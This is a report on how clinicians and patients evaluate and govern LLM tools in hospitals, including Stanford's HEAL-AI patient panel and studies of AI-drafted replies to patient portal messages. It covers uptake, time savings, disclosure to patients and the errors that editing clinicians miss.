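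The perfect score in round 2 covers only the three patients from round 1. When all three physicians rated the questions for all six patients in round 2, two accepted at least 97% as clinically valid and the third accepted 71%. The third physician accepted 74% in round 3.

By round 3, the measure of clear phrasing no longer distinguished between questions, because every physician answered yes for every one. This included questions by LLaMA 3.2, a small model from Meta that a hospital could run on its own computers, even though a readability formula put its questions at grade 9.3 and GPT-4o's at grade 6.8. He and colleagues recommend a finer scale for clarity.

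A finer scale would help, but the patients' ratings suggest that physicians were also the wrong people to judge whether the questions were clear. He and colleagues showed 134 patients ten questions each, written for an imaginary patient with similar conditions. The 52 people in the group with diabetes or liver disease rated their questions only 3.48 out of 5 on average for understandability. The physicians had rated all of those questions as clearly phrased, and the researchers had favoured questions that the physicians rated highly. Nearly two thirds of the patients had a college degree, so patients in general would probably have found the questions harder to understand.

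In rounds 2 and 3, the three physicians' five-point ratings agreed no better than chance, both on how likely a question was to come up and on their willingness to answer it. With so much disagreement among three people, the ratings could easily have missed a modest improvement, so the lack of change in round 3 is weak evidence that the new prompt made no difference.

Physicians' willingness to answer is an odd criterion for a tool that is supposed to help patients speak up. A physician may be reluctant to answer a question because it is irrelevant, but also because it is awkward or takes a long time to answer. In round 3, He and colleagues added examples of well-rated and badly rated questions to the prompt, so the physicians' preferences influenced which questions the tool would suggest to patients. Patients rated the questions only after the last revision, and their ratings did not lead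 to any changes. They tended to prefer questions about daily life and what would happen next to questions about the safety of their medicines. Asking them after round 1 could have influenced which kinds of question the model wrote.

### Who usually does the rating

Most evaluations have been narrower than any of these three. The review of 519 studies that Wang and colleagues cite covered work published up to February 2024, roughly the first year of research after ChatGPT appeared. Nearly all the studies measured accuracy, but only 5% used real patient data. Most of the others used material such as exam questions and invented cases.

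Real patient data may have become more common since then. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, a later review of 187 studies, found that 24.1% used it, although 94.1% still measured accuracy. That review covers only one specialty, so the two reviews don't establish a trend.

Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, examined who does the rating in 71 studies. In 51 of them, all the raters were clinicians from one specialty, and most panels had five members or fewer. Nine studies combined clinicians with other people, such as patients, students or researchers. Yang, Ko and Woo also found clinicians rating how empathetic or comprehensible a text was, and argue that evaluators should choose raters suited to the qualities being rated. Small expert panels are also common in research on patient information. Of the 24 studies in *Evidence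 Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 13 relied on expert panels, typically of two to five people.

### Matching judges to judgements, and handling conflicts

Clinicians are the right people to judge whether advice is medically correct, leaves out something important or could hurt someone. Checking a claim against a diary or a source requires access to the records and some patience more than medical training. Developers can do it, but someone who did not build the tool should repeat at least part of the check.

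Patients and caregivers should judge whether a text fits their lives, whether the tone is bearable and whether they could act on it. Researchers should also check whether they understand it, preferably with a test rather than a rating, because people can think they have understood something when they haven't. For example, researchers could ask a parent what had changed since yesterday and compare the reply with the notes. Behaviour is also better evidence than stated intentions. Healthy Chronos already records activities and goals, so its developers could check whether users followed the tips.

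When two groups disagree, the team should first check that both groups rated the same text, answered the same question and had the same information. The experts' failure to notice false claims about the diaries is not a real disagreement with the developers, because the experts had no way of noticing them.

If the conflict is real and concerns safety or medical fact, the team should treat correctness as a minimum requirement rather than averaging it with other ratings. A summary that gives the wrong dose is unacceptable even if every parent likes it. On tone and clarity, patients' views should normally outweigh clinicians'. But the kanker.nl experts may have been thinking of people missing from the sample, so the team should respond to their criticism by recruiting users who read only basic Dutch and asking them.

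Disagreement within a group is also worth examining. When He et al. recalculated agreement without the physician who gave the lowest ratings, it improved only modestly. It would be more useful to ask that physician why more than a quarter of the questions seemed invalid. If the physician noticed a danger that the others overlooked, that one objection should be enough to change the prompt. If the reason is personal style, the team can go with the majority.

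Some conflicts remain even when everyone has judged what they are qualified to judge. Parents may want a summary every morning, while cardiologists correctly point out that some summaries are incomplete. A physician could correct each summary before it goes out, which takes time away from patients, or the hospital could send them uncorrected with a warning, or not send them at all. Better ratings won't settle which option is best, because the choice is partly a value judgement, like deciding how to set a chatbot's emergency warning. Parents should help the hospital make that choice.

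## Stanford's patient panel, consulted before hospital rollout

Stanford Health Care, a hospital system in California, consults patients before it introduces an AI tool. Its ethics laboratory, the Healthcare Ethical Assessment Lab for Artificial Intelligence (HEAL-AI), trains and pays a standing group of patients and caregivers to discuss tools that staff want to adopt. This is rare in the US, where clinicians, data scientists and ethicists dominate the oversight of AI in healthcare organisations and patients are "largely excluded", according to Mello, Nag and colleagues (2026) in *Engaging Patients in AI Governance*. Two of the paper's four authors, the health-law professor Michelle Mello and the anaesthesiologist Danton Char, run the laboratory, and the other two are patients from its panel.

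By this stage the tool already exists, sometimes as a commercial product. Patients can still affect whether the hospital adopts it, what the hospital tells people about it and how staff watch for errors.

### One assessment, from first interview to decision

The ethics assessment is one part of a wider review that Stanford calls FURM, for Fair, Useful and Reliable Models. In *AI Governance at Stanford*, Magnus states that every AI system proposed for deployment must go through this review. In practice there are exceptions. In *Stanford wields a ‘FURM’ test on AI* (Becker's Hospital Review), Nigam Shah, the hospital's chief data scientist, gives the example of software that transcribes Zoom meetings.

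HEAL-AI's *Our Process* describes how the ethics team first interviews the people proposing a tool to learn how it works and where it would fit into clinical work. The team then gathers the views of the proposers, the staff who would use the tool, and patient volunteers. It speaks to only eight to ten people about each tool because it aims to finish within 30 days.

The team first writes a plain-English explanation of the tool for the patient panel. According to HEAL-AI's *Patient Partner Panel*, it covers what the tool does, why its proposers want it, what is known about its performance, and how it might affect patients and staff. Four panel members then meet on Zoom with a moderator and think aloud about ethical problems and how they would like the hospital to resolve them. The team asks, for example, whether patients should have to consent to a tool, and how a predictive tool should balance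 false alarms against missed cases. The discussion depends heavily on the explanation. For instance, if nobody has measured how well a scribe works for patients who speak through an interpreter, the panel can't get an answer by asking.

The ethics team sorts the interview and focus group transcripts into themes, looking especially for where the expectations of developers, clinicians and patients differ. It drafts a report with recommendations, and the whole panel can read it and suggest changes. A group of AI ethics experts also checks whether the report has missed anything.

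Sending the draft to the whole panel is worthwhile because four people can easily miss something. If one patient in ten would notice a particular problem, a random group of four has about a one in three chance of including at least one who would, while a group of 14 has a 77% chance. The panel isn't a random sample, but the same reasoning roughly applies.

The final report goes to the proposers and to the Data Science Executive Committee, which decides whether the hospital will use the tool. The panel has no vote, so this is consultation, though better organised than most. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* argues that patient involvement has consequences only if an accountable route connects what patients say to the decision. At Stanford, patients' views do reach the committee, but HEAL-AI mentions no duty on the committee to reply to the panel or to explain why it rejected a recommendation.

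The laboratory also gives proposers feedback so that they can make the strongest case for their tool. This helps patients if the proposers fix a problem, but not if they only describe the tool more persuasively. The committee should therefore see the patients' objections as well as the proposers' improved plan. Magnus mentions a committee that reviews the interview summaries along with the ethics assessments, which ought to help.

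### Which tools, and what patients raised

HEAL-AI's *Resources* offers three ethics reports on language-model tools as examples for other hospitals. One covers RadiRead, which helps radiologists write reports on scans. Another covers Copilot, an ambient scribe that listens to a clinic visit and drafts the doctor's note. The third covers a pair of tools for challenging insurers that refuse to pay for care. The reports are undated, and the panel began only in autumn 2024, so its members may not have discussed all of these tools.

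Stanford Medicine's *Michelle Mello on AI, Insurance Denials, and the Future of Health Policy* (2026) describes two tools that help the hospital appeal insurance denials. Insurers reverse about half of appealed denials, but the hospital doesn't have enough staff to appeal every denial. One tool uses past results to find the denials most likely to be reversed. The other looks for missing information in the patient's record and drafts the appeal letter.

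Ranking appeals by their chance of success gets the most reversals per hour of staff time. But it also puts patients with weaker cases lower on the list, even if they need the treatment more. A billing department might not think to ask patients how the hospital should weigh need against chance of success, though patients are well placed to say.

None of these tools interacts with patients directly. Foresman et al. discussed several uses of AI with 17 patients and relatives and found that they were more comfortable with tools of this kind than with ones that do. The panel would probably object more to a chatbot.

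There is little record of what the panel has changed. Stanford Health Policy's *STAT Features Stanford’s Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care* quotes the health news site STAT as saying that patients are "reshaping tech decisions from alert fatigue to missed diagnoses and overnight blood draws". Alert fatigue occurs when staff get so many warnings that they stop responding to them. These topics seem to fit predictive tools better than language models. They also fit the observation by Mello and colleagues that people with long experience of the hospital can point out problems in its workflows. For example, a patient woken at four in the morning for a blood test may notice a problem that an administrator would miss.

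Stanford Health Policy doesn't name the tools involved or say what the hospital did differently. HEAL-AI reports that its assessments sometimes help the hospital to "say no", but gives no example of a rejected tool. Patients' influence on the laboratory's advice to other hospitals is clearer. Mello and Char drew on interviews with patients and other stakeholders for their published recommendations on when a hospital should ask patients' permission to use an AI tool, when it should just tell them, and when it doesn't need to do either.

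Patients quite likely raised things that staff had overlooked, given how often this happened in RECOVER and the Chinese workshops. Outsiders could check this if each published report listed its recommendations, who first suggested them, and what the committee did about them.

### Whether asking patients causes delay

After a year, Mello and colleagues concluded that patients give useful advice about AI without delaying the assessments. This is credible because the panel's members are already recruited and trained when a new proposal arrives, and a single Zoom call can take place in the same weeks as the staff interviews.

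But the 30 days are a target, and everyone who wrote the editorial either runs the programme or sits on the panel. The laboratory could test the claim by comparing how long assessments took before and after patients joined, or by publishing how many met the target. Writing the report is also only part of the delay. If patients persuade the hospital to test a tool on more people before launch, the tool may be months late even if the report is on time. Prompting that extra testing might be the panel's most useful contribution. Stanford Impact Labs' *Healthcare AI* reports that three quarters of American adults worry that healthcare will adopt AI tools before anyone has properly assessed the risks.

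Capacity looks like a bigger problem than speed. Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* describes monthly focus groups, so the panel can discuss about a dozen tools a year if each meeting covers one. Mello says the insurer UnitedHealthcare has more than a thousand active uses of AI, and that Stanford hasn't worked out how to govern AI on that scale. Smaller hospitals also lack Stanford's ethicists and the research grants that help pay for the laboratory, although they can use its free templates.

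Language models make consulting patients harder because one product can do many jobs. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes Scout, a tool at Duke Health in North Carolina that answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record and links each claim to its source. Clinicians write their own instructions for it, and some of these become approved tasks for the whole health system after further review. Stanford has a similar tool, ChatEHR. A panel could discuss types of instruction, though not every individual one. Patients might be happy for a model to summarise their blood tests but object to it searching their notes for signs that they skip their medicines.

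Patients in Britain have done comparable work for longer. In a guest article for Understanding Patient Data, two NHS patients and an ethics lead describe the committee that oversees proposals at the AI Centre for Value Based Healthcare, a consortium that develops and deploys medical AI. Patients sit on the committee alongside clinicians, scientists and data-protection experts, and it had been reviewing proposals for four years when the article was written. This supports Stanford's claim that patients can cope with the technical material. The British patients also have a firmer position because they are committee members and don't depend on a report to convey their views. But this is another account by insiders, and it can't show that patient review adds no time at Stanford.

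UC Davis Health asked far more people before it introduced an AI scribe. It emailed a survey to more than 9,000 patients and about 1,900 replied, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *UC Davis uses patient feedback to guide AI scribe rollout*. Nearly half thought the scribe would improve care, while others worried about its accuracy, their privacy and being recorded. UC Davis Health (2025) says the results informed how it implemented the scribe, though it was already preparing the rollout when it sent the survey. A hospital could combine the two methods by having its panel help write the survey questions, so that they cover problems staff haven't thought of.

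### Who sits on the panel

HEAL-AI recruited the members from Stanford's Patient and Family Partnership Program, so they were already volunteering for the hospital. The laboratory's page gives their number as ten, and Stanford Law School's more recent summary gives 14. STAT's *How Stanford patients help expose ‘fault lines’ in health AI adoption*, published in May 2026, describes one of them, Eric Gries, as "handpicked" by Stanford. Gries cared for his wife while she lived with a mechanical heart pump and then had a transplant, and later for a brother-in-law who also had a transplant.

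Someone with that history has probably seen more of the hospital's daily routine than many of its managers. But people who volunteer for a hospital probably think fairly well of it, and the programme won't include those who left after being treated badly or who never managed to get an appointment. HEAL-AI says that the members differ in health, disability, ethnicity, age and profession, and that some had long careers in computer science while others are new to AI. Its list doesn't mention income, language or insurance.

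The California Health Care Foundation (2025) consulted a wider group, holding 16 focus groups on AI with 172 patients from across the state who varied in language, insurance type, age and ethnicity. Even so, it warns that its findings don't represent all Californians. In *Exploring patient perspectives on how they can and should be engaged*, one patient compared relying on a small sample of patients to "garbage in-garbage out".

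Training makes the members even less typical of patients. A member who understands false positives can challenge a proposer's figures, which most patients can't do. But a member who has read many explanations of AI tools can no longer tell the hospital how a new one will strike someone who has read none. Members also get to know the ethics team, which may make it harder for them to be blunt.

The hospital could therefore rely on the panel for trade-offs and workflow, and ask other people about first impressions. To find out whether a notice about the scribe is clear, it could show the notice to ten people in a waiting room. Replacing a few panel members each year would also help, although the hospital would lose some of the experience it had paid for.

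### What administrators add

Administrators have to ask whether the hospital can afford a tool and make it work. Stanford HAI's *Making AI Work for Health Care* (2024) explains that the wider FURM review covers a tool's projected finances, its fit with the hospital's workflow, and plans for monitoring it. Shah says there that even a good model may help only 50 patients, and that its benefit depends on whether staff have the time and resources to use it. In a quote on an NYU site, Shah asks whether a tool that improves care is viable if it raises the cost of that care by 20%.

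Patients also have an interest in the cost. HEAL-AI's interviews cover it, but its list of what the plain-English explanation contains does not include it, so the panel may be unable to judge whether the money for an AI scribe would be better spent on another nurse.

Liability is another reason to involve administrators. Mello notes that a hospital can be liable for fraud if it submits false information to an insurer, so it has an incentive to have a person check the letters a model drafts. It is less certain how thorough those checks will be. Administrators can decide how many letters each employee has to check in an hour, which may matter more than a rule requiring someone to look at them.

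Executives also influence what reaches the panel. Duke University (2024) distinguishes AI strategy from the governance that reviews particular tools. In setting the strategy, executives decide what kinds of tool the health system wants and what it can spend on installation and training. Stanford Health Care says patients help guide how it selects and uses AI tools, but HEAL-AI's assessment begins only after someone has proposed a tool. Patients who would rather have AI that shortens the wait for an appointment have little opportunity to say so when they are reviewing a radiology tool.

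Only administrators can turn a tool down. At another Californian system, UCI Health, vendors first complete a questionnaire on privacy, transparency and bias. A committee that includes the chief medical officer, the chief nursing executive, lawyers and operational leaders then reviews the proposal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Who gets to say, ‘yes,’ to AI at UCI Health?*. Refusing can be difficult in a hospital that is proud of its technology. Mello told STAT that clinicians and managers easily "fall in love with technological solutions", especially at Stanford. A patient panel's objections could still help an administrator who has doubts, because enthusiastic colleagues would find them harder to dismiss than a complaint about the budget.

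## Drafted replies to patients' messages, revised after clinicians used them

In July 2023, Stanford Health Care began testing a tool that drafts replies to patients' messages. Its patient panel didn't start work until more than a year later, so the first people to comment on the drafts were the clinicians who had to send them. Hospitals that tried the tool could compare what clinicians said about it with logs of what they did, and the two often differed.

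The tool is meant to help with a growing workload. Olsen (2026) reports in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* that the number of patients' messages to American clinicians rose by 153% between 2020 and 2025. Office visits also rose, so the messages do not seem to have replaced other work.

### How a draft reaches the clinician

Epic, which makes the electronic record system used at Stanford and many other hospitals, announced a pilot of drafted replies in April 2023. The American Society of Nephrology's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care* says many health systems have since rolled the tool out widely.

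*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Stanford that drafted replies for clinicians. When a message arrived, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a small OpenAI model, sorted it into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork. Each category had its own prompt, which combined instructions with the patient's message, facts from the record such as age and allergies, and the note from the last clinic visit. A larger model, GPT-4, then wrote a draft. The clinician saw the draft next to the patient's message and could start from it or from a blank reply, but no reply went to the patient until the clinician sent it.

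Stanford's version skipped messages that were not in English, had attachments, or came from someone writing on the patient's behalf. These made up 20% of the messages clinicians answered. Patients who don't write in English, and many caregivers, therefore missed any benefit but also avoided the risks.

### What Stanford's clinicians did and said

The pilot lasted five weeks and covered 162 clinicians in primary care and gastroenterology. On average, they used a draft for 20% of the replies where one was available. The table shows how this varied by job. The last column gives a satisfaction score, which is the percentage of people who would strongly recommend the tool minus the percentage who would not.

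| Group | Clinicians | Drafts used | Satisfaction (−100 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care physicians and advanced practitioners | 83 | 15% | 13 |
| Primary care nurses | 4 | 11% | −60 |
| Primary care pharmacists | 8 | 44% | 71 |
| Gastroenterology physicians and advanced practitioners | 58 | 24% | −19 |
| Gastroenterology nurses | 10 | 29% | 50 |

The 20% is an average of individual rates, so someone who answered five messages counts as much as someone who answered 500. Overall, clinicians used about 14% of the drafts. The ten gastroenterology nurses accounted for roughly a third of all the drafts used.

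The drafts did not save time. Clinicians took an average of 260 seconds to read and answer a message before the pilot and 268 seconds during it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet 12 of the 13 survey comments about time were positive. The pharmacists used the drafts most and liked them best, but their replies took 54 seconds longer on average than before, so their enthusiasm is not evidence that the drafts made them faster. There were only eight pharmacists, so this increase could also be due to chance.

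Clinicians did report feeling less burdened. Their mental workload score fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and their work exhaustion score fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 4. Garcia and colleagues suggest that editing may be less tiring than writing even if it takes as long. This is plausible, but clinicians ignored most of the drafts, so the tool would have had to provide a lot of relief in a small share of replies. Only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed both surveys, the study had no comparison group, and Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's novelty may have improved the scores.

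The survey comments were more useful for finding faults. Clinicians commented most on tone, with 14 negative comments and ten positive, and one called the drafts "robotic". Eight of 11 comments on length and nine of 18 on relevance were negative, including complaints that drafts were vague or did not reflect the question. One clinician, who would normally answer a refill request with "Yes, I will send!", said the draft was almost a whole letter, though the researchers counted this comment as praise for thoroughness. Some clinicians wanted longer, warmer replies and others wanted short, formal ones, so no single change of wording would have satisfied everyone.

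### A revised prompt in Wisconsin

Afshar, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers*, tested whether a better prompt would make clinicians use more drafts. They followed 27 physicians for eight months at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. For the first four months, the physicians received drafts based on prompts that the hospital's clinical computing specialists had adapted.

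The team then rewrote the prompt. A specialist wrote a version in everyday language, and ChatGPT paraphrased it 20 times. The team kept the five paraphrases with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a model finds a piece of text, and added three to five examples of good replies. They generated five drafts from each prompt, compared all 25 with a set of ideal answers that the hospital's experts had invented, and chose the prompt whose drafts were closest in meaning. The procedure therefore optimised the prompt for the experts' idea of a good reply and did not use patients' opinions.

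After the main study, the hospital gave the tool to 17 nurses as well and provided more training.

| | Original prompt | Revised prompt | Revised prompt, with nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April to August 2023 | August to December 2023 | December 2023 to February 2024 |
| Users | 27 physicians | The same 27 | 44, including 17 nurses |
| Drafts | 3,882 | 3,723 | 2,573 |
| Drafts used | 778 (20.0%) | 549 (14.7%) | 920 (35.8%) |
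| Drafts given a "thumbs down" | 12.0% | 8.2% | Not reported |

Across the two main periods, the physicians used 17.5% of 7,605 drafts. With the revised prompt, they gave fewer thumbs down but also used fewer drafts. After adjusting for differences between physicians, Afshar and colleagues calculated an odds ratio of 0.43, meaning that the odds of a thumbs down fell by 57%. The unadjusted figures show a smaller drop, of about a third.

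Afshar and colleagues suggest that physicians had already made up their minds about the drafts and didn't change their habits when the drafts improved. Another possibility is that some physicians had stopped reading the drafts. They would then have had no reason to click the thumbs-down symbol, so complaints and use would both have fallen even if the drafts were no better. No group kept the original prompt, so the study cannot separate the effect of the new wording from that of four more months with the tool.

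### Better wording or better-chosen users

Use of the drafts fell by five percentage points, to 14.7%, after the team changed the prompt's wording, then rose by 21 points, to 35.8%, after nurses joined. This suggests that who gets the drafts matters more than how well the prompt is written. However, the 35.8% covers all 44 users, and the extra training may have changed the physicians' habits too. If the physicians still used 14.7% of their drafts and the nurses received half of all drafts, the nurses used about 57% of theirs. If the training led some physicians to use more of their drafts, the nurses' rate of use would be lower.

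In the Stanford pilot, gastroenterology nurses liked the tool, but the few primary care nurses used it least and disliked it most, so giving it to nurses isn't a general solution. The kind of messages each person answers is a likelier explanation for who finds it useful than their profession. The gastroenterology nurses sent an average of 247 replies each during the pilot, compared with 19 for each physician or advanced practitioner in the same department. A standard draft is probably more helpful to someone who answers the same questions about bowel preparation every day than to a physician who gets only the questions that nobody else could answer. Before choosing users, a hospital could check its logs to see who answers which messages, and ask those people which replies they find repetitive.

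Wording still matters, because clinicians won't keep using bad drafts. The Wisconsin nurses saw only drafts from the revised prompt, so worse ones hadn't already put them off. If first impressions are as persistent as Afshar and colleagues suspect, hospitals should collect comments from a few clinicians and revise the prompt before giving the tool to everyone. A hospital could test this by randomly assigning new users to the old or the new prompt.

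A high rate of use is also not a good goal in itself. Nurses may accept more drafts because the drafts suit their work, or because they feel less free to reject them. In a later study at the Mayo Clinic, a nurse rated drafts and often commented that someone should discuss the reply with the treating physician before sending it. A hospital that moves drafted replies from physicians to nurses must decide who is responsible for the medical content.

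### Drafted replies in 2025 and 2026

Both pilots used models from 2023, and hospitals have adopted the technology quickly since then. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 31.5% of the 2,174 American hospitals they surveyed used some form of generative AI in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to within a year. Everson and colleagues warn that some hospitals adopt these tools without complete safeguards.

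*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, published in May 2026, covers 35 studies of drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In live pilots, clinicians used few drafts and edited nearly all of those they used.

A Dutch study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025), followed 100 clinicians at a university hospital in Groningen for 16 weeks in 2024. The clinicians made real use of a draft in only about a quarter of 919 replies, which is not far from the American figures. They started from the draft more often, in 58% of replies, but in more than half of those cases less than 10% of the wording in the final reply matched the draft. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues point out that some clinicians may have clicked the wrong button.

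Use also varied widely between specialties, from 21% of replies in oncology to all 27 in orthopaedics. All the specialties had the same prompts, and Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues recommend testing separate prompts for each.

The evidence on whether drafts save time is mixed. In Groningen, replies took a median of 153 seconds when clinicians made real use of a draft and 157 seconds when they started from blank. Clinicians with a useful draft spent less time writing but took longer to begin. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per reply in a study at NYU, though reviewing and editing might cancel this out. *AI drafts for patient portal replies* describes a 2026 Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, which found that drafts could add editing work.

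Overton (2026), in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, summarises a study in which replies took longer after clinicians adopted the tool, but were faster when clinicians used a draft. After-hours work did not fall. One explanation is that clinicians use drafts for easy messages, which they would have answered quickly anyway, and lose time on the rest by reading and rejecting drafts. A Stanford clinician had complained in 2023 of having to read each draft before starting on the patient's request. Comparing replies that used a draft with those that didn't can therefore make the tool look faster than it is. It would be fairer to choose at random which messages get a draft and count the time spent on all of them.

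### What hospitals could change, and what Epic controlled

Hospital engineers could rewrite the prompts and choose which facts from the patient's record to include. Hospitals also decided which staff received drafts, how to train them, and what to tell patients. Epic controlled much of the rest, including the four message categories and, in Wisconsin, the maximum length of a draft and the temperature, a setting that affects how much a model's wording varies. UW Health could use only one prompt across its specialties, so it could not give dermatologists and psychiatrists drafts in different styles.

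The clinicians in Groningen couldn't see the prompts, and an agreement with Epic prevents Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues from publishing them. Other hospitals can't learn from the Groningen team's revisions, and patients can't find out what instructions were used to draft the replies they get. The team fixed some faults before launch, over three to six rounds of changes in which clinicians on the hospital's AI team reviewed drafts and caught errors such as "no ears" for hearing loss.

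Some complaints need more than a new prompt. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) reports findings by Poursoltan and colleagues that edits about clinical interpretation took physicians the longest per message, but scheduling edits took the most time overall because they were so frequent. Changing the instructions about tone won't give the model the next free appointment. It needs access to the appointment book, or the hospital could send scheduling questions to the staff who manage it.

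The Mayo Clinic's radiation oncology department built its own system, in which one model searches the patient's records, including a specialised radiotherapy database, and a second writes the reply. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of this system with Epic's tool on 51 messages. Six of the department's clinicians rated the drafts without knowing which system had written them.

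| | Epic | Mayo, with GPT-4.1 | Mayo, with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 4.27 | 4.39 |
| Editing needed (1 = none, 4 = major) | 2.38 | 1.46 | 1.41 |

The clinicians thought about 70% of the drafts from Mayo's system needed no editing, compared with 28% of Epic's. Some raters said Epic's drafts offered reassurance without answering the question. Clinicians at Stanford had made a similar complaint three years earlier.

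This is good evidence that a hospital can get better drafts by building more of the system. It doesn't show which part improved the drafts, because the systems differed in their models, prompts and access to records. The comparison also left out administrative requests and questions that needed live information, so it provides little evidence about the scheduling edits that took physicians so much time. The clinicians estimated how much editing each draft needed but did not have to send any of them. All three systems told one man with prostate cancer to repeat a blood test every six months, which was wrong for him.

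Few hospitals have engineers like Mayo's, but Epic has begun to give its customers more control. Landi (2026), in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*, reports that organisations can create their own AI agents in Epic's software and connect them to other companies' applications. This could let hospitals fix more of the problems clinicians complain about, but it also means each hospital has to test more of its own system.

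### When anyone asked the patients

Patients had been receiving replies based on these drafts for about six months before Duke University's health system surveyed patients about the idea, from October to December 2023. The results appeared in March 2025 in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025). In the meantime, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024) published *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, which they believed was the first study of satisfaction with AI replies to questions from a record system. Participants were more satisfied with the AI's replies than with clinicians', but they were judging answers to other people's questions.

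The Duke team surveyed the 2,511 volunteers on its patient advisory committee, and 1,455 responded. Each read up to three imaginary exchanges: a request for a refill, a question about a side effect, and a question about a scan that might show cancer. A physician or GPT-3.5 had written each reply. The researchers told participants that a human had written it, told them that AI had, or did not mention the author. They assigned these labels at random, so some were false, which let them separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label.

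On five-point scales, people rated the AI's replies 0.30 points higher than human-written ones for satisfaction and 0.43 points higher for making them feel cared for. But labelling a reply as AI-written lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with labelling it as human-written, and by 0.09 points compared with no label. Overall, 78% were satisfied with replies labelled as AI-written, 82% with those labelled as human-written and 81% with unlabelled ones. The label's effect did not depend significantly on how serious the subject was.

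The preference for AI text is based on only one AI reply and a few physicians' replies for each of three topics, which limits how far it generalizes. The AI's replies were also longer and more detailed, and busy physicians tend to write briefly. The participants were older, better educated and more often White than the members who didn't take part. They compared text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by humans, whereas in practice patients usually get a mixture of the two.

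The finding about labels is more important for hospitals. Cavalier and colleagues conclude that hospitals should tell patients when AI was used, because the 0.09-point drop in satisfaction is small and patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from. That seems right, since the drop measures how people feel when they learn about the AI, and hiding it would not make them any happier about its use.

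Patients helped choose the wording of the disclosure. The team asked participants to rank five statements, and Duke adopted the winning one, which 33% put first: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." But clinicians and patient-experience staff had written all five options, partly to make patients feel comfortable with automation. The winning statement is accurate if the doctor rewrote the draft, but misleading if the doctor only glanced at it before sending it. A hospital could ask patients what they think the sentence means, as well as whether they like it.

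The survey respondents' wishes were inferred from their satisfaction, and they weren't asked whether they wanted to be told. Later polls included that question. In one, 72% of American adults said it was extremely or very important for a provider to tell them about using AI in their care (Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). Nearly half don't know whether a provider has ever done so (Mukherjee, 2026, *Most Americans want providers to disclose AI use*). At UW Health, patients got a general notice that AI might help to draft replies, but individual messages carried no label. In September 2026, health leaders were still debating whether hospitals should disclose AI use at all (Bruce, 2026, *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?*).

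A Gallup poll described in *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) found that patients are more open to AI making decisions about their care than providers assume, but that human oversight is what persuades them. With drafted replies, that oversight consists of one busy clinician reading the text before sending it.

### Errors that clinicians don't notice

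Clinicians can only complain about errors they notice. If a physician sends a draft without spotting a mistake, the log records a draft used with little editing and no thumbs down, which looks like a success. The drop in complaints in Wisconsin therefore can't show that the revised drafts were more accurate. Garcia and colleagues report "no adverse safety signals" at Stanford, but they measured use, time and clinicians' opinions, none of which would reveal an error the clinician had missed.

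Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, watched nine eye surgeons in India answer common questions about cataract surgery. The surgeons wrote some answers from scratch, edited GPT-4o's drafts of others, and revised the rest by telling the model what to change. When they could edit a draft directly, they changed only 34 of 144. They caught some clear mistakes, such as a statement that the operation involves no needle in the eye. But one surgeon, who normally tells patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, left in advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong". Another worried that the drafts "can manipulate our thinking".

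The drafts still seem to have made the answers safer overall. Other surgeons rated answers written from scratch as harmful 14 times, compared with seven times for edited drafts and five for drafts changed by instruction. A draft can supply details that a surgeon typing quickly leaves out. But if surgeons share a blind spot, those rating the answers would miss the same errors as those editing them.

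Researchers can measure missed errors more directly by planting them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Reading a mammogram is very different from checking a letter, and a real product that was wrong so often would soon lose its users' trust. But the experiment shows that experience doesn't fully protect people from being misled by wrong suggestions.

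Studies of other clinical documents suggest that editing catches many errors but not all. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports that one of 50 drafts checked described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed these details, but the least experienced left them in. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, residents edited hospital-stay summaries written by either a model or a physician. Even after editing, senior physicians found slightly more false content in the model's summaries, though most of it was minor.

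To find such errors, hospitals need checks that don't depend on the clinician who sent the reply. They could plant known mistakes in practice drafts and count how many of them the clinicians catch. They could also have a second clinician compare a sample of sent replies with the patients' records, concentrating on drafts that were sent almost unchanged. In Wisconsin there were about 200 such drafts among the 7,605.

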